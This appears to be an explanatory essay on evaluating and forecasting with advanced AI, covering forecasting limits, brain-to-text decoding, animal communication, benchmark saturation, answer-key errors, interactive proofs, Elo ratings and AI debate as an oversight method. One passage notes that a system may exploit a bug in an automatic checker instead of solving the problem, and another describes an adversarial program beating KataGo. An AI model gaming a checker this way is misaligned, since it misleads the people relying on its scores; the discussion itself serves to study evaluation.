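The 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Francis Halzen for work on the IceCube neutrino detector. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) scored eight AI systems and one betting market on how well they had predicted the winner. The score is the sum of squared errors across all candidates, so a forecaster who named nobody would get 1. Every forecaster did worse than that. Claude Fable 5.1 came closest with 1.064, and the market got 1.309. Only one system listed Halzen, giving him a 1% chance in one of three runs. Members of the Nobel committee could presumably have done much better the day before, so this failure reflects missing information more than weak reasoning.

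Football results depend partly on luck, and the betting market already forecasts them well. During the 2026 World Cup, a research group had four AI agents search the web and forecast every match. *AI World Cup 2026* reports that none of them beat the market's Brier score.

Conditional forecasts estimate the chance of one event if another occurs, for example the chance of a recession if a certain party wins an election. About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander interviewed expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. Forecasting whether the party's win would cause a recession is harder still, because a recession that has already begun may help the party win. A forecaster would have to hold such factors fixed. A machine could make a separate forecast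 for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, which is far too many for a person.

Like human forecasters, AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI progress. Alexander recalls that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that year. One event happening after being given a 5% chance proves little, but a long series of surprises in the same direction shows poor calibration.

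### Why no system could predict everything

Genewein and colleagues caution that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. It wouldn't be omniscient either.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 metres after ten million years, but after 100 million years it becomes 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 30 million years.

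Weather is hard to predict far ahead because errors in the smallest swirls of air grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the last. Since the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s, researchers have usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks, but that limit is uncertain. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting data of an AI weather model to fit the weather that actually followed, and got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead, although the real atmosphere may be less predictable than the model.

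Some outcomes are uncertain no matter how good the measurements are. According to standard quantum mechanics, no earlier observation can reveal whether a radioactive atom will decay within its half-life. The best possible forecast is 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 even if a superintelligence makes it.

Other outcomes are fully determined but take too long to calculate. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that requires squaring a number about 80 trillion times, keeping only a remainder after each step. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a million computers are no faster than one. Rivest expected the answer to take about 35 years, but Bernard Fabrot found it in 2019 after three and a half years of computing. Rivest had a shortcut because he knew the prime factors of a number in the puzzle. A cleverer system may find shortcuts that people have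 missed, as happened with matrix multiplication in 2026, but some calculations may not have one.

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome, as in a bank run. Suppose a road has a 90% chance of a traffic jam if nobody expects one, and each ten points of published probability keep enough drivers away to lower that chance by six points. The chance after a published forecast of p is then 0.9 − 0.6p. The only correct forecast is about 56%, because publishing it makes the chance of a jam 56%. The forecaster can expect a Brier score of about 0.25, which is worse than the 0.09 expected from a correct forecast kept secret.

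If a stubborn person stays seated whenever a published forecast says she will probably stand, and stands otherwise, no published forecast can score better than 0.25. A forecaster who kept the prediction secret might be right every time.

### What "oracle-like" could mean

If perfect prediction is impossible, a sensible standard is how close a system gets to the best attainable score. One could measure the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

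(reference score − system's score) / (reference score − best attainable score)

For the event with a 70% chance, always saying 50% gives a reference score of 0.25, and the best attainable score is 0.21. A system that averages 0.22 has achieved three quarters of the possible improvement.

The best attainable forecasting score is usually unknown, because history happens only once. It is easier to estimate in a simulated world. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute uses the strategy game Freeciv to study causal forecasts, since researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. If they replayed the same position a thousand times and one side won 700 times, they would know its chance of winning was about 70%.

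Lead time is a useful substitute measure for real-world forecasts. If a system's forecasts six months before an event are as accurate as those of the best human team one month before, the system has a five-month lead. Lead time can be compared without knowing the limit of predictability, and it shows an advantage that a tiny difference in Brier scores can hide.

It seems reasonable to call a system oracle-like if its predictions get near the attainable limit in many unrelated fields, well ahead of the best human teams with their usual tools. A high score in one field isn't enough. Tide tables have predicted high water years ahead since the nineteenth century, and in 2024 Google DeepMind's weather model GenCast outperformed the leading European forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures, up to 15 days ahead, but neither can forecast elections. An oracle-like system should also recognize when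 an outcome can't be predicted, and give a 50% chance that a radioactive atom will decay within its half-life.

No current general system is oracle-like by this standard. The best ones match expert teams over a few months, which may be near the limit of what can be predicted for some questions and far from it for others. Beating the market price will also become harder as more AI systems trade, since the price will reflect their forecasts.

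### Decoding language from brain activity

Decoding thoughts is easier to score than prediction when the experimenters know what a person heard or was trying to say. The work that Morris and colleagues cite includes a 2023 study by Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, who used a scanner to measure blood flow in the brain without surgery.

1. Each of three people listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner.
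2. The researchers trained a model to predict a person's brain scan from the words that the person was hearing.
3. For a new scan, a language model proposed many possible word sequences. The program kept those whose predicted scans best matched the real one.

Blood flow takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so each brain image mixes the effects of more than 20 words. The program therefore recovers the gist better than the wording. When a person heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the program produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". It worked barely better than chance on people it hadn't been trained on, and people could block it by silently naming animals or telling themselves another story.

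Implants are far more exact. In 2024 Nicholas Card, Sergey Stavisky and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man with ALS, a disease that had left his speech hard to understand. They placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. As he tried to talk, their system identified 97.5% of his words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute. But it decoded his brain's commands to his mouth and throat, which falls well short of reading thoughts.

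Inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, is closer to that. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford used implants to decode it in four people. With a vocabulary of the same size, accuracy reached 74% for the best participant. The team also kept the decoder off until the person thought of a password, which the system recognized more than 98% of the time. Both the scanner study and the implants depend on many hours with a cooperative person, and nobody has shown that a machine can read wordless ideas or memories at will.

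These tests can mislead because the language model can write plausible sentences without any information from the brain. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Hyejeong Jo and colleagues fed random noise to programs that others had built to turn electrical signals from the scalp into text. The programs did about as well on the noise as on real recordings.

In a good test, a person would secretly draw one of 1,000 sentences and think it, and the decoder would have to pick the right one from the recording. Guessing would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers should repeat the test with noise or someone else's recording, and the decoder should then do no better than chance. Failure on the original test would be harder to interpret, because the information may not have reached the electrodes, and then no decoder could recover it.

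### Communicating with animals

People can already communicate with animals to a limited degree. In Mozambique, Yao honey-hunters use a trill and a grunt to call a wild bird, the greater honeyguide, which leads them to bees' nests. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in 2016 that this call raised the chance that a bird would guide them to 66%, from 33% with other sounds. In the last century, Karl von Frisch worked out that a honeybee's waggle dance indicates the direction and distance of food. A superhuman system would have to go well beyond single signals like these.

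AI has helped researchers find patterns that people had missed. In 2024 Michael Pardo and colleagues trained a program on 469 calls of wild African elephants. For 27.5% of the calls, it correctly identified the elephant being addressed, compared with 8% for a control. The same year, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas, the short bursts of clicks that sperm whales exchange, and found that the whales combine 18 rhythms with five tempos and other variations. Nobody knows what any of the combinations mean, and a complex pattern, such as a piece of music, need not carry a complex message.

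In 2024, the Jeremy Coller Foundation and Tel Aviv University announced the Coller-Dolittle Prize for communication with animals. To win the annual $100,000 award, a team must use a non-invasive method and the animal's own signals, work in more than one context, and show that the animal responds measurably when researchers broadcast a signal. The grand prize, either $500,000 in cash or a $10 million investment, requires two-way communication in which the animal doesn't recognize that it is communicating with humans, a condition modelled on Alan Turing's test for machines.

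Laela Sayigh and colleagues won the first annual award in 2025 for work on bottlenose dolphins in Florida. Each dolphin has its own whistle, which works somewhat like a name. The team found that many dolphins also share other whistles, including one that seems to be an alarm and another that seems to be a reaction to something unexpected. This is evidence of a small shared vocabulary, which is still far from conversation.

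The conditions exclude some easy successes. A robot can send bees to a chosen place by performing their waggle dance, but only in the context of foraging. Duck calls are harder to exclude, because a skilled hunter can imitate both a greeting and a feeding call, and the ducks come without recognizing a human. Deceiving an animal is therefore weak evidence of understanding it. A stricter test would require the system to tell the animal something it couldn't have guessed, such as which of several boxes contains food, and to learn something that only the animal knew.

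Researchers can check a claimed translation of animal calls, even without a dictionary, by testing whether it predicts behaviour. If a program translates one monkey call as "danger above" and another as "danger below", researchers can play both from a hidden speaker and record where the monkeys look. Random guessing would get 30 or more of 40 trials right only about once in 900 tries. Pardo's team ran a similar test with 17 elephants, which reacted more strongly to calls originally addressed to them than to calls addressed to others.

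Playback can also test whether a call stands for a thing or only triggers a reaction. In 1999 Klaus Zuberbühler and colleagues played eagle alarm calls to Diana monkeys and, five minutes later, the shriek of an eagle. The monkeys hardly reacted to the shriek, as if they already knew about the eagle. When the same shriek followed a leopard alarm, they reacted strongly.

Testing a translator on long exchanges may not require any animals. In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (2025), Orr Paradise, David Gruber and Adam Kalai propose translating a conversation turn by turn and then shuffling the turns. If the translation is good, the original order should usually make more sense than the shuffled one. The program must translate each turn separately, since otherwise it could invent a coherent story. They tried the method on human languages with little available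 data and on invented languages. It would work only for animals whose communication is complex enough for the order of turns to matter.

Even a translation that passes every test may be more specific than the monkey's call. "Eagle!", "danger above" and "look up" would lead to much the same behaviour in most situations, but a fluent translator has to choose one. Experiments like Zuberbühler's can rule out some translations. If the remaining ones never differ in anything an animal does, the choice between them may mostly reflect distinctions that English makes.

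## Testing a system that outperforms its examiners

Most tests of AI systems compare them with people, or with answers that people already know. Genewein and colleagues point out that such comparisons become uninformative once systems pass the best humans. If experts get 90% on an exam and two systems get 100%, the exam can't show whether one system is far better than the other. Measuring how well a system predicts human writing doesn't solve this, because a perfect prediction of what a chemist will write includes her mistakes.

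Researchers can measure superhuman performance at a single task, such as chess, but nobody has designed a finite set of tests that measures it in general. Genewein and colleagues doubt that people would easily recognize a superintelligence, especially if it were given only mundane tasks. For example, a system that could redesign a country's power grid might write much the same thank-you letter as one that couldn't. Developers would also find it harder to improve such systems, because they couldn't tell which changes had helped.

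### Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Nature paper on the exam, explains that models were already scoring over 90% on popular older tests.

The new exam was a leading measure for less than two years. In April 2025 the best score on its text-only questions was 18.6%, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). By August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%. In October Moonshot reported 70.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest score listed in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, but that model could use tools, unlike the models behind the other two scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*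 now lists the full exam as a legacy test and uses a selection of 1,000 questions instead.

Because the answer key contains mistakes, the highest score a perfect system could get is unclear, and a score of 70% may leave less room for improvement than it seems to. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had experts and AI models check every question. They confirmed 668 as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The corrections range from badly formatted symbols to wrong answers. With them, the average scores of eight models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the corrections didn't change scores on other questions, roughly a quarter of the questions had such a fault.

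The organizers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which probably made this worse. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers in the key, and models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. The models fail the remaining 190. They are also marked wrong on nearly all of the 50, because they don't give the key's wrong answer. The exam then has about 240 questions, and the key is wrong for about 21% of them.

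Expert vetting doesn't reliably prevent such errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer show which is better. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measures saturation by the spread of scores among models of the same period. If five models score 30, 45, 60, 70 and 85%, the standard deviation is 19 points. If their successors score 95, 96, 96, 97 and 97%, it is less than one point. On a test of 500 questions, luck alone would produce differences of that size. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), examined 60 widely used benchmarks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of them were highly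 saturated. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was 43%.

Examiners can learn more from easy questions by requiring a system to answer them consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models scored 96 to 98% on single attempts but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed across repeated attempts and variants of the same task. This approach can separate systems that look identical on an ordinary test. A system that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of answering 100 independent questions in a row correctly, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. But the approach measures how rarely a system makes mistakes, not how hard a problem it can solve.

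### When the model corrects the answer key

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Before AI, a world expert could have solved a typical one in about a day, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would have needed much longer. One problem is to find the distance between the first disturbances when a fluid flows over a flat plate at a given speed. Solving it takes a three-dimensional simulation.

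Two correct formulas can look different, so the researchers asked for numerical answers. For example, 1/(1 + √2) and √2 − 1 are easy to recognize as equal when both come out as 0.41421. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of less than three dollars. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right.

At first the researchers thought Astra had made several more mistakes. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts had corrected these errors, Astra's answer to each of these problems was right.

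As models improve, a disagreement with the answer key becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. If a model errs on 20% of the questions, independently of the key's errors, the model is wrong in about five out of six disagreements. If it errs on only 1%, the key is wrong in about five out of six. (These figures leave out the rare cases in which the model and the key are both wrong.) Examiners also have little reason to recheck an answer when the model agrees with it, so they may never notice a mistake that the model and the experts share.

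Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues note that whoever sets such a problem has an unfair advantage, because they can start from the equation and draw the curve. The solution also involved some play on the terms in the question.

A correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses rubrics to grade the parts of each physics problem. The five models tested solved 49% to 68% of whole problems that asked them to derive a published result. Without outside material, they solved 19% to 74% of those that changed a theory's conditions and asked what would follow. The two benchmarks use different problems, so the lower scores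 may not be due to the grading alone, but Zhang and colleagues did find conceptual errors and missing arguments.

### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

The physicists could settle their disagreements with Astra because a mistake is easier to see once someone has pointed to it. For some questions, checking an answer is so much easier than finding one that the examiner needs hardly any skill. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He reportedly spent his Sundays for three years finding those factors, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in minutes.

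An examiner can often confirm that a system's answer is good without being able to confirm that it is the best. If a system claims that a van can visit 200 towns in under 5,000 kilometres, it can show the route, and the examiner can add up the distances. But the system may have nothing comparably simple to show that no shorter route exists. Whether a route under 5,000 kilometres exists is a problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, but a "no" may not.

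Random tests can make checking even easier. Suppose a system claims to have multiplied two matrices A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns, to get C. Repeating the work by the standard method takes about a trillion multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed choosing a random column r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes only about 300 million multiplications. If C is wrong, each comparison exposes the error at least half the time, so the chance that 20 comparisons all miss it is less than one in a million.

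A formal proof works for a much larger range of mathematical questions, including claims that something doesn't exist, and a computer can check it before anyone has read it through. In laboratory science, an experiment can play a similar part, though more slowly. When researchers in South Korea announced in July 2023 that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature, other laboratories made samples and had mostly ruled this out within weeks. A system trying to get a high score from an automatic checker may exploit a bug in the checker instead of solving the problem.

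### How a weak examiner can question a powerful system

Some true claims have no short evidence that an examiner could read, but a system may convince the examiner by answering questions. Suppose a colour-blind examiner holds two balls that look identical to her, and a system claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, the system could only guess, and it would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. So 20 correct answers in a row would make her almost certain that the balls differ, even though she can't see the difference.

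Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. A powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier, who can do ordinary arithmetic and choose random numbers, that a claim is true. An honest prover should succeed, and a dishonest one should almost always fail, whatever it says.

A small example is counting the true-or-false settings of x and y that make the statement "x or y" true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula f(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. All the arithmetic below keeps only remainders after division by 101.

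1. The prover claims that the four values of f add up to 3.
2. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, with x left open. The prover sends f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = x + 1. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 + 2 = 3, and continues.
3. The verifier picks a random value for x from 0 to 100, say 5. The prover's formula gives 6, so the prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 6.
4. The prover sends f(5, y) = 5 − 4y. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 5 + 1 = 6, and continues.
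5. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 5 − 28 = −23. The verifier calculates f(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 without help, and accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover had claimed that the sum was 4. It would have needed a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. The true formula is x + 1, and two different straight lines cross at most once, so the formulas differ at the verifier's random x with a probability of at least 100/101. At x = 5, the false formula gives 11 and the true one gives 6, so the prover would have to defend a new false claim in the next round. Its chance of getting through both rounds is at most about 2%, and using a much larger prime than 101 makes that chance negligible.

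The verifier could have checked four cases directly, but a statement with 100 variables has about 10^30 cases. The same protocol takes only 100 rounds, and the verifier calculates the whole formula only once, at the end. It works because two different formulas of this type give different values at almost every point, so checking a random point is very likely to expose a lie about even one case.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan discovered this way of checking a count, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to prove a result known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Many games belong to PSPACE, because deciding whether a player can win means deciding whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on. Shamir's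 method translates "for every" into multiplication and "there is" into a similar operation, and keeps the resulting formulas simple enough to check. Interactive proofs can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with that much memory could try every possible conversation and work out the prover's best replies.

In principle, then, a system could convince someone who plays the board game Hex badly that a position on an enormous board is a win, without that person following the strategy. In practice, an honest prover may have to add up 10^30 terms, so a superintelligence might be right about a position and still lack the computing power to prove it this way. The method also requires a question with an exact mathematical form, which "Will this drug be safe?" does not have. And because the protocol tests only whether a claim is true, a simple program on a huge computer could pass it without being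 intelligent.

### Ratings from contests

A contest needs no correct answers, only rules that decide who won. The Elo rating system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, predicts the score of player A against player B as

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. With equal ratings the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. After a game, a player's rating changes by a fixed factor, say 20, times the difference between the actual and the expected score. A favourite with a lead of 400 points gains only about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat.

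The Elo rating scale has no upper limit. If each new chess engine scores 91% against the one before, each will be rated about 400 points higher than the last, even if the engines passed the best human long ago. Genewein and colleagues mention games like chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as one way to test superhuman systems.

But the ratings place all players on a single scale of strength, which can badly mispredict results. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to attack KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, but human amateurs could beat it easily. KataGo also beats those amateurs, so no set of ratings for the three can predict all of these results. A system's rating therefore depends on which opponents it has faced.

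Ratings also become less informative when perfect play leads to a draw, because two nearly perfect players will draw almost every game. And a high rating applies only to the game that produced it. Artificial Analysis extends the method to office work by comparing pairs of models' results, but a judge must decide which result is better. If the judge can't tell an excellent report from a merely good one, the ratings won't reflect the difference.

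### Tests that a computer generates

A program can also write the test. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026), which Genewein and colleagues describe, generates tasks at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce the data. The system being tested has to find the pattern in some data, describe it compactly and predict what comes next.

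For example, the rule "multiply by 3 and keep the last two digits", starting from 7, gives 21, 63, 89 and 67. A harder task might also reverse the digits of every fourth number. The generator computes the answer from the rule, and it can keep making rules longer. Each bit added to a rule's length doubles the number of possible programs, from about a million at 20 bits to about 10^18 at 60. A system that keeps succeeding as the rules get longer must be using some better method than trying every program.

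The generator's own rule produces the data but is not guaranteed to be the shortest one that does. If a system finds a shorter rule, the examiner can easily confirm that it is better than the answer key by running it and checking that it produces the same data. A more serious problem is that a short rule can be hard to find. Cryptographers design short programs whose output looks random to anyone without the secret key, and there may be no system that can predict it. It is also unclear how well finding short rules measures the ability to treat a disease or run a company.

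One system could also set problems for another, which researchers call a setter-solver test. Mathematicians in Renaissance Italy held similar contests. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fiore each set the other 30 problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fiore's within hours, while Fiore solved hardly any of Tartaglia's. If the setter's goal is to win, it has a reason to look for problems its opponent can't solve, so the test can become harder as both sides improve. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could look for the smallest set of tests that best distinguishes a group of systems.

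The setter has to have the answer to each problem, since otherwise it could set impossible ones. But it can build a problem from an answer that it couldn't have found by solving the problem. For example, it can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant and set the solver the problem of finding the factors, much as the physicist could draw a curve from an equation that no model recovered. A fair contest would let each side set only problems that a fresh copy of the setter could solve without being given the answer.

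Setter-solver tests also can't yet replace people where no automatic check exists, because models are still poor at designing evaluations.

### Unsolved problems as the exam

An exam made of open problems has no answer key for the model to memorize, and each correct answer goes beyond what people had achieved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the 652 problems by Paul Erdős that were listed as open in August 2026, based on their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without help and for at most $300. Of the five AI models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

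Lean checks the proofs, so the main risk of error is in the problem statements, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, and Epoch AI had an AI translate the other 18. If a translation differs slightly from what Erdős meant, a model could solve the wrong problem.

The low score is consistent with AI having settled so many famous open problems that year. Those successes came from many attempts, often with larger budgets, at whichever problems turned out to be within reach. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems and the budget in advance to compare models fairly.

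Such small numbers make the comparison imprecise. Two successes in 68 attempts are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere between about 0.4% and 10%. Failures are hard to interpret too, because nobody knows whether a problem is just out of reach or far beyond it, or whether it has a solution within the usual axioms. Once somebody publishes a solution, later models may have been trained on it, so the examiner needs a new problem.

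First Proof avoids some of this by using research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so the examiners know a solution exists. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems right in the second round, in June 2026. People have to grade the proofs, which limits how many problems the organizers can use.

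Genewein and colleagues also suggest measuring progress toward much broader goals, such as advancing science in general, or a system's effect on economic productivity. A system that advanced medicine, engineering and physics at once would show breadth that no list of mathematical problems can test. But major discoveries are rare, so such a measure would give slow and noisy results.

### Fields with and without a verifier

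All these methods work best where someone or something can reliably check an answer, and fields differ greatly in this respect.

| Field | What can check an answer | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | a proof checker | minutes or hours |
| Computer code | tests, or a formal proof about the program | minutes or hours |
| Laboratory science | an experiment that others can repeat | days to years |
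| History | newly found documents or objects | unpredictable |
| Policy | later events, or a trial in some places first | years |
| Ethics | nothing that everyone accepts | no fixed time |

Even near the top of the table, a check may cover only part of the question. A program can pass a thousand tests and then fail on an input that nobody tried. Ease of checking also varies within a field. Chandra and colleagues found checkable problems harder to collect in some areas of theoretical physics than in others. Quantum field theory, for example, naturally provides many difficult calculations with definite answers.

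Historians occasionally get a test as good as an experiment. In 1952 Michael Ventris proposed that Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Crete and Greece, recorded an early form of Greek. The archaeologist Carl Blegen applied Ventris's readings to a tablet that Ventris had not seen. The signs beside a drawing of a three-legged cauldron read "ti-ri-po", or tripod. But no new find can settle why the Roman Empire fell in the west, because nobody can rerun history with one cause removed.

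The same difficulty affects policy. A government can test a school programme by introducing it in towns chosen by lottery and comparing them with the rest, but it can't test a peace treaty this way. If a system recommends a treaty and twenty years of peace follow, the treaty may have kept the peace, or the peace may have lasted without it.

In ethics, examiners can check a system's answers for factual errors and contradictions, but they have to judge its conclusions by their own moral views. Many educated Europeans in 1700 would have marked down an essay that condemned all slavery. If today's examiners have similar blind spots, they would mark down a system for having better moral judgment than theirs, and they couldn't easily tell it apart from a system that was wrong.

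Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped the judge would find it easier to spot a lie once an equally capable opponent had pointed it out. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tried this with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. However, the debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine. A debate about ethics has no such text to settle disputed facts.

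Cleaning up exams can strengthen their bias toward checkable fields. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and classed questions that depend on subjective conventions as uncertain. This is sensible if the aim is a reliable answer key, but it makes a model's score on the repaired exam even weaker evidence of its judgment in history or ethics.

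### Whether success in mathematics carries over

Testing would be easier if examiners could infer a system's skill at policy from its results in mathematics. Skills such as keeping track of a long argument and noticing one's own mistakes are useful in both. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. AI forecasters now match expert humans on many political and economic questions, although those answers take months to check.

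Developers use automatic verifiers in training as well as in tests, so models get the most practice on the tasks that are easiest to test. A model might therefore excel at mathematics even if it lacked good judgment elsewhere. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has broad ability. If a broadly able system would pass a mathematics exam 95% of the time and a narrower one 80% of the time, a pass should raise the estimate only to 54%. If the figures for an unfamiliar task are 60% and 20%, a pass should raise the estimate to 75%. Passing the unfamiliar task is much stronger evidence of broad ability, even though broadly able systems fail it more often.

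There are also direct signs that ability doesn't carry over fully. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports this mismatch, although its evidence dates from May and models have improved since. Chandra and colleagues, whose problems Astra almost finished, say that current agents are not good at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier, equally interesting one. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents concentrated on details physicists would find dull. Both observations come from the researchers' experience, not from measurement. Scale Labs, part of the company that helped make Humanity's Last Exam, cautions that a high score alone would not suggest that a system can do research on its own.

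Researchers could measure how much ability carries over by asking questions whose answers nobody can check until later. The US National Archives, for instance, keeps individual census records closed for 72 years and will open the 1960 records in 2032. A system could use other sources to infer where particular families had moved and what work they did, and historians could grade its answers when the records open. If these answers were about as accurate as its answers to questions historians can check now, that would be some reason to trust its other factual claims about the period. It would be much weaker evidence about its explanations of why those families had moved.
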